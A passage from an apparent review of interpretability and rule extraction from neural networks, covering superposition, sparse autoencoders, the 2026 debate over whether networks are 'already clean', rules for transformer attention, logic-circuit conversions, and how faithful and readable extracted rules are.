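As long as only one concept is present at a time, the activation pattern identifies it. But neuron 1 is on for cats, cars and violins, which are otherwise unrelated, so the rule "IF neuron 1 is on THEN cat" would be wrong for two of the three.

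The rule "IF neurons 1 and 2 are on THEN cat" does better, although neither condition means anything by itself. It fails when concepts occur together. A picture of a car on a bridge turns on all four neurons, so the rule gives the wrong answer, "cat". A cat and some bread, or a violin and a dog, could produce the same pattern, and no rule about these neurons could distinguish these cases. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. With hundreds of neurons, there are many more combinations, which need to overlap only slightly, but a rule might then need a long list of conditions to pick out one concept.

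A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Another is that the network has enough neurons for its concepts, but the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. For instance, if two neurons compute 0.8x + 0.6y and −0.6x + 0.8y, each depends on both concepts, x and y, even though there is a neuron available for each concept. Rules about single neurons would be misleading here too, but undoing the mixture would fix them completely.

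### Sparse autoencoders

If networks use superposition, an obvious remedy is to find the concepts first and write rules about those. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It takes a layer's activations h, converts them into a longer list of numbers f, called features, and tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(hA + b)

ĥ = fB + c

Here A and B are tables of weights, b and c are lists of biases, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Training minimises

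‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active features so that only a few are active at a time. In the example with four neurons, a feature for "cat" could be ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 − 1), which is 1 for a cat and 0 when any of the other five concepts appears alone. With six such features, every concept would have its own condition. But for the car on the bridge, all six features are 0, so the autoencoder detects neither object.

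Errors like this add up in real models. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations in a language model with the rebuilt ones usually makes its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A rule about features can therefore be wrong about the original network because it misdescribes the rebuilt activations or because these differ from the real ones.

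The features are also not always the most useful units. The podcast Latent Space discussed cases in which classifiers trained directly on the activations were better than features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. Some concepts may not fit into a single feature. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, described image models in which "rabbit" takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

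Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a language model's computation takes no more neurons than it does sparse autoencoder features. This removes one of the main reasons for training a second network, which makes the problems above harder to accept.

### The "already clean" dispute

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong about superposition. He had helped create the view he was attacking, since his work with Olah on InceptionV1 at OpenAI gave the field its standard examples of polysemantic neurons.

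*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes Cammarata's new interpretation of the cat and car neuron. He thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Like the neuron for vertical rails, it would then have one meaning that is missing from the usual list of concepts. Almost any two objects share some shape, so the interpretation needs a test. If it is right, other V shapes should also activate the neuron, and cat faces and cars seen from angles that hide the V should not.

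Cammarata also reinterprets the example that introduced superposition, in which a neuron for cars fed into several neurons for dogs. He and Olah had thought the network was storing "car" in the dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers retrieves it, and that he has never seen another example.

Cammarata's strongest evidence is a retrained version of InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data but added architectural improvements that have since become common, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions had broader meanings. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for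 different kinds of car. If networks combined unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, the small versions should instead have had many arbitrary mixtures.

Bau and colleagues had already found that more concepts matched neurons in ResNet, a newer design, than in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1). But they also found that batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, reduced the number of matches, so not every improvement makes neurons easier to interpret.

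For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. Neurons in many of these models multiply two weighted sums, one of which first goes through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The second sum can be negative, so a neuron can be strongly positive for some inputs and strongly negative for others. Cammarata calls these two sides its poles and interprets them separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

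He believes most of the apparent mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

If Cammarata is right, rules can use neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder, but the choice of threshold would still matter. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. A condition with a high threshold would mean "the text is about the *Titanic*", but one with a low threshold would also cover steam engines. Each neuron would also need two conditions, one for each pole, instead of a single "on" condition.

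Even if 90% of poles have one main job, a long rule is likely to include some that don't. For a rule with ten conditions, each using a typical pole, the chance that all ten poles have one main job is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Counting poles with two related jobs as readable raises this to about 74%. Cammarata warns against relying on his percentages, because they depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

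### The replies

The summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting includes three critical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

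Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts neurons whose role a person can describe. Explaining how a model arrives at its answers also requires knowing how those neurons combine, which a dictionary of all the neurons would not provide. In rule extraction, clear names for neurons would make individual conditions readable but would not guarantee that short, accurate rules exist. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no such rules for many inner layers of much smaller networks.

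In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team explained that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. By that standard, rules about neurons are worth extracting if they help with a task such as detecting harmful behaviour, even if the network as a whole isn't "clean".

Potts's objection is the easiest to settle, because a hunch about neurons can be tested. Cammarata himself conceded that some readers had drawn overly strong conclusions from the essay and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

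### Tests on language models

The first technical follow-up came from Cammarata and others at Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many groups of neurons ("experts") for each token (a word or part of a word). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, so a rule condition with a strict threshold would cover most of what the neuron does.

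They also had AI agents describe each neuron, and another model used the description to predict when the neuron would be strongly active. This model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The result is good, but the test was fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. It is also weak evidence of how well the description would work on ordinary text. If a neuron is strongly active in only 1% of passages, most positive predictions would be false alarms, as with a test for a rare disease.

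A harder test was to switch off a neuron and replace its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper, although judged by its inputs alone the neuron looks polysemantic (responsive to unrelated concepts).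 A rule that uses this neuron to predict the output "John" would therefore make sense, even though no simple description of the input covers both questions. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They also found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, most of them related to that fact, so changing a few rarely makes it answer wrongly. A rule can therefore be correct but incomplete, because it names only one of several groups of neurons that could have led to the answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

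In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in a language model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in its neurons. One reason is that overlapping concepts everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons are suitable units for rules, but the numbers in the residual stream are not.

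The most direct challenge to the word "clean" comes from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the *number* of neurons rose in all four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts:

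| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons if one includes the "shared expert", a group of neurons that is always in use and that Goodfire had left untouched. This is less impressive than the 7.8% that Goodfire reported for the other experts. Cammarata's 90% estimate had yet to be tested at the end of November 2026.

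These counts are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main function, but they limit what rules could achieve. A rule that accounted for everything the largest Gemma 3 model does with a single token might need hundreds of thousands of conditions, too many for anyone to read even if each were perfectly named. Rules about one narrow behaviour could be far shorter, since most of those neurons presumably affect other parts of the prediction.

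## Rules extracted from language models

Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate layers of neurons with attention layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the neuron layers process information at each position in the text separately, while the attention layers move information between positions. Rules about a language model have to cover both, and the layer-by-layer methods so far cannot handle attention.

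### Why attention is hard to turn into rules

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of activations for each one. An attention layer contains several parallel heads. From each token's activations, a head calculates a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. To update the current token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of every token in view, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. For example, if the current token's query is (2, 1) and three tokens in view have the keys (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the scores are 3, 1 and 0. The weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so most of the information comes from the first token.

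Attention scores are hard to turn into rules because they multiply query activations by key activations, and both change with the text. A ReLU neuron multiplies activations by weights that stay the same after training, which is why a full activation pattern reduces a ReLU network to one linear formula. Cox, Sun and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LEAF*, when they turned a small transformer into lookup tables for a fast chip. If an activation can take 16 values, a table of its products with a fixed weight needs 16 entries. A table for the product of two such activations needs 256, and every score adds up many products. They used tables for the steps with fixed weights and computed the products of activations with ordinary arithmetic.

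An exact rewriting does exist. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, replace each product with squares:

ab = ½ [(a + b)² − a² − b²]

This leaves only functions of a single number, but it requires much more computation. For a text of N tokens, they proved that any exact method without products needs at least N² extra function evaluations per head just for the scores. In one block of a small image transformer, their version needed 61 times as many evaluations as the original. Such a translation would be even harder to read than the network, so methods that aim for readable rules approximate attention instead.

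### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their rules describe features from sparse autoencoders, not neurons. Each rule specifies which features of the incoming tokens activate a feature of an attention head's output.

Two scores determine the rules. The attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current token directs attention to tokens with some other feature. The value score measures how much that other feature then raises or lowers the output feature.

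The simplest type is the skip-gram rule, a pattern that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One output feature in the first layer follows the rule

IF "If" appears earlier AND the current token is "then" THEN the feature is active

Whatever stands between the two words makes no difference to the rule.

An absence rule adds a condition that must not hold. Another feature is active at the end of web addresses, when the current token is "com" and "://" appears earlier, but its activation drops if the text also contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is almost zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so it barely lowers the activation directly. But "com" has a higher attention score with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079), and because attention weights must add up to 1, "twitter" takes weight from "://". The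 contribution to the feature is 0.119 if all the weight is on "://", but 0.056 if the two tokens share it equally. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature most would probably miss this rule, because those texts don't mention Twitter.

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. An attention head can count by using the marker at the start of the text as a fixed reference. If the marker and every "games" get equal weight and all other tokens get none, one "games" receives 1/2 of the weight, two receive 2/3 in total, and three receive 3/4. A threshold of 0.7 would then be met only when "games" appears at least three times.

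To find the rules, Friedman and colleagues had to choose among about 600 million pairs of input features for each output feature. They kept the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 with the highest attention scores. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring on sample texts how much the output feature would respond to a small change in the pair's attention score. The top pairs, joined by "or", form the description of the output feature.

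Friedman and colleagues tested how well rules predict whether a feature is active at a given position. They sampled 100 features per head and compared the passages that activated each feature most with random passages in which it was inactive. They found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, and that the rules work better in early layers than in later ones.

That test was lenient, as they acknowledge, because random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature. For the "If … then" feature, a rule that checked only for "then" would probably have done almost as well. The test also left out absence rules, which seem to be common. The paper reports them for over a quarter of first-layer features in one passage and over a third in another, and for most features overall. When Friedman and colleagues inserted the distracting word into texts that activated a first-layer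 feature, the activation fell, and each extra copy lowered it further. This is good evidence that the absence rules describe something the model does.

First-layer rules are readable because their input features correspond to particular tokens. In later layers, the input features need rules of their own, so the descriptions grow, much as they do when DeepRED substitutes one layer's rules into the next. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, is still motivated by a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

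### Converting a whole network into logic

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, replaced entire transformers, including attention, with logic circuits. They converted DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2 with six blocks, and the first six blocks of BERT, a Google model from 2018. Each block consists of an attention layer and a neuron layer. Both models had received extra training to classify short texts, and both take their answer from the activations of a single token, the readout token.

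The circuit replaces the activations that pass from one block to the next with symbols. Each ordinary token is in one of 64 states, and the readout token is in one of 16. Each token also has one of 256 word codes, which depends only on the token itself. Every condition in the circuit is a true-or-false statement about these symbols, such as "this token is in state 12" or "head 3 selects at least two tokens in state 40".

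Like DeepRED, the conversion works backward from the output. The states that enter the last block need to record only the distinctions that block uses, so two states that it treats alike can be merged. The same reasoning gives the states for the block before, and so on back to the input.

For each block, Li and colleagues ran the original network on the training texts and recorded which combinations of conditions occurred and which state came next. This gives a truth table with most of its rows missing. Suppose that there are three conditions and that only three of the eight possible combinations occur:

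| P1 | P2 | P3 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | A |
| true | false | true | A |
| false | true | true | B |

"IF P1 THEN A, OTHERWISE B" fits every row. The method can ignore P2 and P3 because nothing in the data contradicts the shorter rule. But a new text might produce one of the five missing combinations, and the network might then do something else. (The real tables are much wider, and the rules may disagree with some of the rows, since the recorded states are noisy.)

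Attention becomes manageable because queries and keys now take few values. The circuit translates each token's state into one of 16 query codes and one of 16 key codes, and translates its word code into one of a separate set of 16 key codes. It computes each score by adding whole numbers from small tables, such as a 16 by 16 table for query and key, and adjusting for position. The head then makes a yes-or-no choice about each token instead of using softmax weights. It selects every token whose score is within 3 points of the highest, so with scores of 9, 7 and 2 it selects the first two. In a second version of the circuit, learned rules make this selection from the codes and positions, without any scores.

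In the last block, every condition that holds for the readout token adds a whole number of votes, positive or negative, to each class. The prediction is the class with the most votes.

A mistake in one block can give the next block inputs that did not occur during fitting. So once all the blocks were in place, Li and colleagues refitted the rules on the states that the circuit itself produces, much as DAGGER trains a tree on the situations that its own decisions lead to.

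They also fitted the circuits only on examples that the network classified correctly, which for DistilGPT2 were 3,032 of 3,257 training tweets. This choice favours accuracy in the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. In one run, it raised the DistilGPT2 circuit's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3% and lowered its agreement with the network from 72.0% to 71.0%.

### How much the circuits capture

Li and colleagues compared the circuits with a simple word-count model, which gives each word piece a weight for each class and adds up the weights. The table shows the percent accuracy on new texts, with DistilGPT2 first and BERT second. The last four tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

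| Task | Network | Circuit | Circuit with learned selection | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion of tweets | 74.7 / 80.0 | 67.7 / 71.1 | 56.4 / 61.8 | 64.0 / 63.8 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.3 / 86.4 | 77.7 / 78.8 | 69.9 / 74.7 | 76.3 / 77.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 80.1 / 81.6 | 70.7 / 70.5 | 65.9 / 65.6 | 67.0 / 67.5 |
| Paraphrases | 76.5 / 80.9 | 67.1 / 67.2 | 65.6 / 68.0 | 68.1 / 64.7 |
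| Acceptable grammar | 74.2 / 75.7 | 67.0 / 67.1 | 68.7 / 68.6 | 62.9 / 64.0 |

It is an achievement for a circuit of this kind to work at all, since earlier layer-by-layer methods often failed on much smaller networks. But word counts are a weak baseline. On tweets, DistilGPT2 is 10.7 points more accurate than word counts, and its circuit recovers 3.7 of those points, about a third. BERT's circuit recovers 45% of the corresponding gap. On the GLUE tasks, the circuits average 70.6% and 70.9%, only 2.0 and 2.5 points above word counts, or about a fifth of the gap. By this measure, the circuits miss most of what the networks do beyond counting words.

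Always giving the more common answer would beat every circuit in the last two rows. About 68% of the sentence pairs in the paraphrase test are paraphrases, and about 69% of the sentences in the grammar test are acceptable.

The version with learned selection comes closest to a pure set of rules, but it does worse on most tasks. On tweets, it matches DistilGPT2's answers 58.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the word-count model.

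The best evidence for the circuits comes from 2,000 tweets collected for other tasks. On these, the main DistilGPT2 circuit agreed with the network 62.3% of the time, and the word-count model only 42.8%. For BERT the figures were 62.7% and 47.3%. So the circuits captured something from the networks that the word-count models lack, but it may come from the word codes rather than from logic. These codes are based on the network's representation of its vocabulary, so a word absent from the training tweets still shares a code with similar words, whereas the word-count model has learned nothing about it.

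Converting fewer blocks preserves more of the network. Agreement on emotion is 89.9% when only DistilGPT2's last block becomes a circuit, and it falls with each additional block, to about 71% when all six are converted. Li and colleagues prove that the circuit's total error is at most the sum of the errors of its parts, so the errors don't compound, but their sum can still be large.

### Reading one decision

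Li and colleagues read the DistilGPT2 circuit's decision for the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji. The circuit answers "sadness", 495 votes ahead of "joy". In the last block, 61 conditions hold for the readout token, and these three favour sadness over joy the most:

| Head 0 selects a token with | Token in the tweet | Others in the same group | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
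|---|---|---|---|---|
| a certain word code | exhausted | feel, feeling, alone | +75 | −19 |
| another word code | cry | bad, lack | +37 | −50 |
| a certain state | exhausted | heart, miss, lost | +79 | −3 |

This explanation is sensible, and exact for the circuit. The three conditions account for 263 of the 495 votes, and the rest come from the other 58 conditions and the votes each class starts with.

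Head 0 selects every token in this short tweet, so the attention rule does no filtering. The first two conditions are met whenever the tweet contains a word from a particular group, which a word-count model could also express if someone grouped its words beforehand. The third depends on a state that earlier blocks may have changed, although the words in its group suggest that it works similarly. A more informative example would be a tweet containing a negation that the circuit handles correctly but a word-count model does not.

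The explanation also covers only the last step. Written out as logic, the whole DistilGPT2 circuit contains 228,101 conditions, only 1,436 of them in the rules that move tokens from state to state. Nearly all the others belong to the tables for codes and scores. A reader would have to go back through the earlier blocks to find out why "exhausted" is in its state.

Both networks are small classifiers. DistilGPT2 has 82 million parameters and the shortened BERT has 67 million. They choose among two or four labels, while a model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Li and colleagues leave such models to future work, so their results give little evidence of whether the method would work on a current chatbot.

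### Short programs in small transformers

The circuits may be long partly because there is no short procedure for judging the emotion of a tweet. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that do have a short procedure, such as sorting numbers or finding the most frequent letter. They trained small transformers on these tasks and translated each transformer into a program in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of attention and neuron layers. Then they deleted every part of the program that made little difference to the output.

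A four-layer network for finding the most frequent letter was converted into a program of 16,201,616 lines, which was then cut to three. The short program counts how often each letter occurs and picks the one with the highest count. A one-layer network for the same task was converted into a program of 56 lines, which was also cut to three.

Another network had learned to copy a string in which no token repeats. Its program labels every token with the token before it. To continue the copy after "k", it finds the token labeled "k" and outputs that token. Unlike a skip-gram rule, this procedure works for any token, not just "k".

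Huang and colleagues counted a translation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network at every relevant position for at least 90% of inputs. In the first set of tasks, translation succeeded for all eight where a network trained on short inputs could also handle longer ones, and for none of the three where it could not. In a second set, about which symbols may come next in a string, it succeeded for nine of the 14 networks that could handle longer inputs and for none of the other three. Networks that have learned a general procedure therefore seem much easier to describe in rules. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but suggest that it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

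### Rules that people write

In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) extract only the conditions from a language model and let people write the rules. Their standard example is

IF bridge AND San Francisco AND USA THEN Golden Gate Bridge

The rule expresses what its author believes, but the model may work quite differently. This rule would also apply to the city's other big bridge, the Bay Bridge.

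The method needs example texts in which people have labelled the tokens that express a concept. It finds the sparse autoencoder features whose average activation differs most between labelled and unlabelled tokens. It then picks the threshold that separates the two groups with the highest purity, as NeuroLogic does. When the model processes a new text, each concept whose activation exceeds its threshold becomes a fact. Forward chaining, as in an expert system, then derives conclusions from these facts. The method can also adjust the model's activations to push its answer towards those conclusions.

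Helff and colleagues tested ActivationReasoning on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which a model judges whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. On five-step puzzles, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B alone was right 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. With ActivationReasoning, it was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 66.4% for GPT-4o, a much larger 2024 model from OpenAI.

The comparison is uneven because ActivationReasoning receives each puzzle's rules in logical form, while the other models have to work from the text. The rule engine also does the deduction, and it does not get worse at long chains, which explains why accuracy was almost the same for one step (95.0%) as for five. The result shows that the features can identify the concepts in a puzzle reliably enough for the rule engine to deduce the answer from them. Llama evidently reasons badly by itself on these puzzles,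 and the result does not show how it does that reasoning.

Describing the concepts indirectly is a harder test for the conditions. In another set of puzzles, Llama had to match the colours of a train's cars to a country's flag. With ActivationReasoning, it solved 74.7% of them when the text named the colours and 62.7% when the text used comparisons, such as "like a tomato" for red. Without ActivationReasoning, it solved 41.0% and 29.7%, respectively.

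Helff and colleagues also used rules such as "IF terrorism THEN unsafe" to detect harmful text in 14 categories. With one autoencoder feature per category and no further processing, the average accuracy was 57.9%, against 50% for guessing. Small decision trees over several features raised the average to 83.0%, but reached only 62.0% for misinformation. The single unprocessed feature for that category had been close to guessing, which suggests that the autoencoder had no feature that matched it well, and rules cannot correct for a condition the features don't detect.

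## Testing whether the rules are faithful, readable and provable

Most of the rule sets described so far came with a fidelity figure, measured on test inputs from the same source as the training data. This figure is an average, so it can be high even if the rules fail completely on some of those inputs.

### What a fidelity score can miss

Suppose a bank compares extracted rules with its network on 1,000 past loan applications, 20 of them from farmers. The rules differ from the network on all 20 farmers and on 30 other applicants. Their overall fidelity is 95%, but their fidelity for farmers is zero. The bank would discover this only if it calculated fidelity for farmers separately, which it has no particular reason to do.

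Rules that match the network on every test input may still differ from it on others. If the rules differ from the network on 1% of all inputs, there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that they agree on 300 inputs picked at random. This calculation assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, which is not always true. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays very well but did worse on images from elsewhere. It had relied on traces of one X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients.

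A simplified version of the network might output "high risk" exactly when an image comes from that machine, as 300 of 1,000 test images do. Suppose an extracted rule based on lung damage outputs "high risk" for 275 of those 300 images and for 25 of the other 700. It disagrees with the network on 50 images, so its fidelity is 95%, and doctors would find it convincing. But in a hospital without the machine, the network never outputs "high risk". If the rule still labels 300 of 1,000 patients there "high risk", its fidelity falls to 70%. The rule matched the network's outputs in the first hospital only because lung damage and the machine went together there, so it never described what the network was doing.

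A fidelity figure also depends on how researchers count inputs that no rule covers. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (2025), extracted rules from image classifiers in two stages. A small network first estimates how likely each little patch of an image is to belong to each class. A larger network then classifies the image from these estimates and the pixels. The rules describe the larger network, with conditions such as "the patch at this position has a probability of at least 68% for the digit 0". On the training images they match it perfectly by design. On new images, the results were as follows:

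| Images | Rules | Training images per rule | Reported fidelity | Images no rule covers | Fidelity on covered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,825 | 473 | 99.1% | 2.1% | 99.0% |
| Faces (happy or not) | 7,277 | 23 | 91.5% | 16.0% | 89.9% |
| Animals and vehicles | 22,233 | 6 | 76.6% | 24.4% | 69.0% |

Boutay and colleagues count an image that no rule covers as a match, because the network's prediction is then used. The last column excludes these images, which makes little difference for digits but lowers the figure for animals and vehicles by more than seven points.

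They also suggest that the rules sometimes do better than the network. This is rare for animals and vehicles, where the rules are 72.8% accurate and the network 92.7%. Going by their figures, the rules were right in only about 4% of the cases where the two disagreed.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong," because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one decision in ten. A person affected by a decision cannot tell whether the explanation is right for their case, so they cannot trust the explanation or the model behind it.

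An explanation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But most such programs use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A rule about race can therefore predict their outputs fairly well even if they never use race. Rudin would prefer to call such approximations "summaries of predictions".

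For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a model that people can read from the start. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. Different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped far more than changing the algorithm, because it exposed mistakes in the data.

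The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. The two rules for the alarm network match it exactly and are easier to read than its weights. Rudin would answer that the alarm network was interpretable all along. But by that standard, any network with a short exact description is interpretable, even if nobody has found the description, and the purpose of rule extraction is to find it. The argument also applies only to explanations that cover every input. The rule "IF a > 0.9 AND b < 0.3 THEN alarm" does not cover most pairs of readings, but it is correct for every pair it covers.

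Another reply is that imperfect explanations can still help with debugging. A Royal Society briefing quoted in *Review of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Finance Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists finding a system's vulnerabilities as one reason to want explanations. In the X-ray example, the rule "IF the image comes from this machine THEN high risk" would lead developers to the fault even if it held for only 90% of images, and they could confirm it by testing images from other machines. A patient told the same rule usually can't check it. Rudin objects that developers who use explanations have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

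Readable models also don't match neural networks on every task. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features such as age and income, and *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* takes a similar view of lending data. Rudin concedes that deep learning is much more accurate for images, but thinks researchers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. The gap of 20 percentage points for animals and vehicles shows how much a pure rule set can lose, although a model designed to be readable might do better than extracted rules.

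Stan and colleagues recommend extracting rules when an organisation must explain a model's decisions without retraining it, but they warn that the rules can diverge from the model they describe.

### What people can do with rules

Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies, few of which tested explanations on people. Most papers on rule extraction assume that shorter rule sets are clearer.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested this assumption with made-up rules for choosing meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a set of rules and three facts about an alien. They then had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one of the facts would make a difference. The analysis covers 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly those who had passed the practice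 questions. The table gives the effect on the time per correct answer, with the range across the two settings:

| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 7.9–13 seconds |

New concepts had statistically significant effects in both settings, but length did in only one. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no clear difference. None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports earlier experiments of the same kind, in which longer explanations also slowed people down but had much less effect on accuracy.

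The type of question affected accuracy more. People made more mistakes when they had to say what would happen if a fact changed than when they had to predict a recommendation. This is a concern for rule extraction because someone who has been refused a loan is likely to ask whether a change in their circumstances would change the decision.

Rules about neurons may also be slow to read because they introduce new concepts. A condition like "P4 holds" is a newly defined concept, even if someone has worked out that P4 stands for a stroke leaning left. If the result about new concepts carries over to these rules, one unfamiliar neuron adds about as much reading time as five or six extra lines.

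Experiments disagree about which format is best, and the answer probably depends on the question people are using the rules to answer. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) found that people answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables than with trees or rules. But *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one study in which trees were better than tables for investment decisions, and another in which structured text was better than both for finding the conditions that lead to an action.

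Results are more consistent for how rules are connected. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students answered most accurately with two kinds of unordered rule set and least accurately with a list joined by "else if", where each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. Students took less than half as long with the more compact kind of unordered set as with the rules from two older methods.

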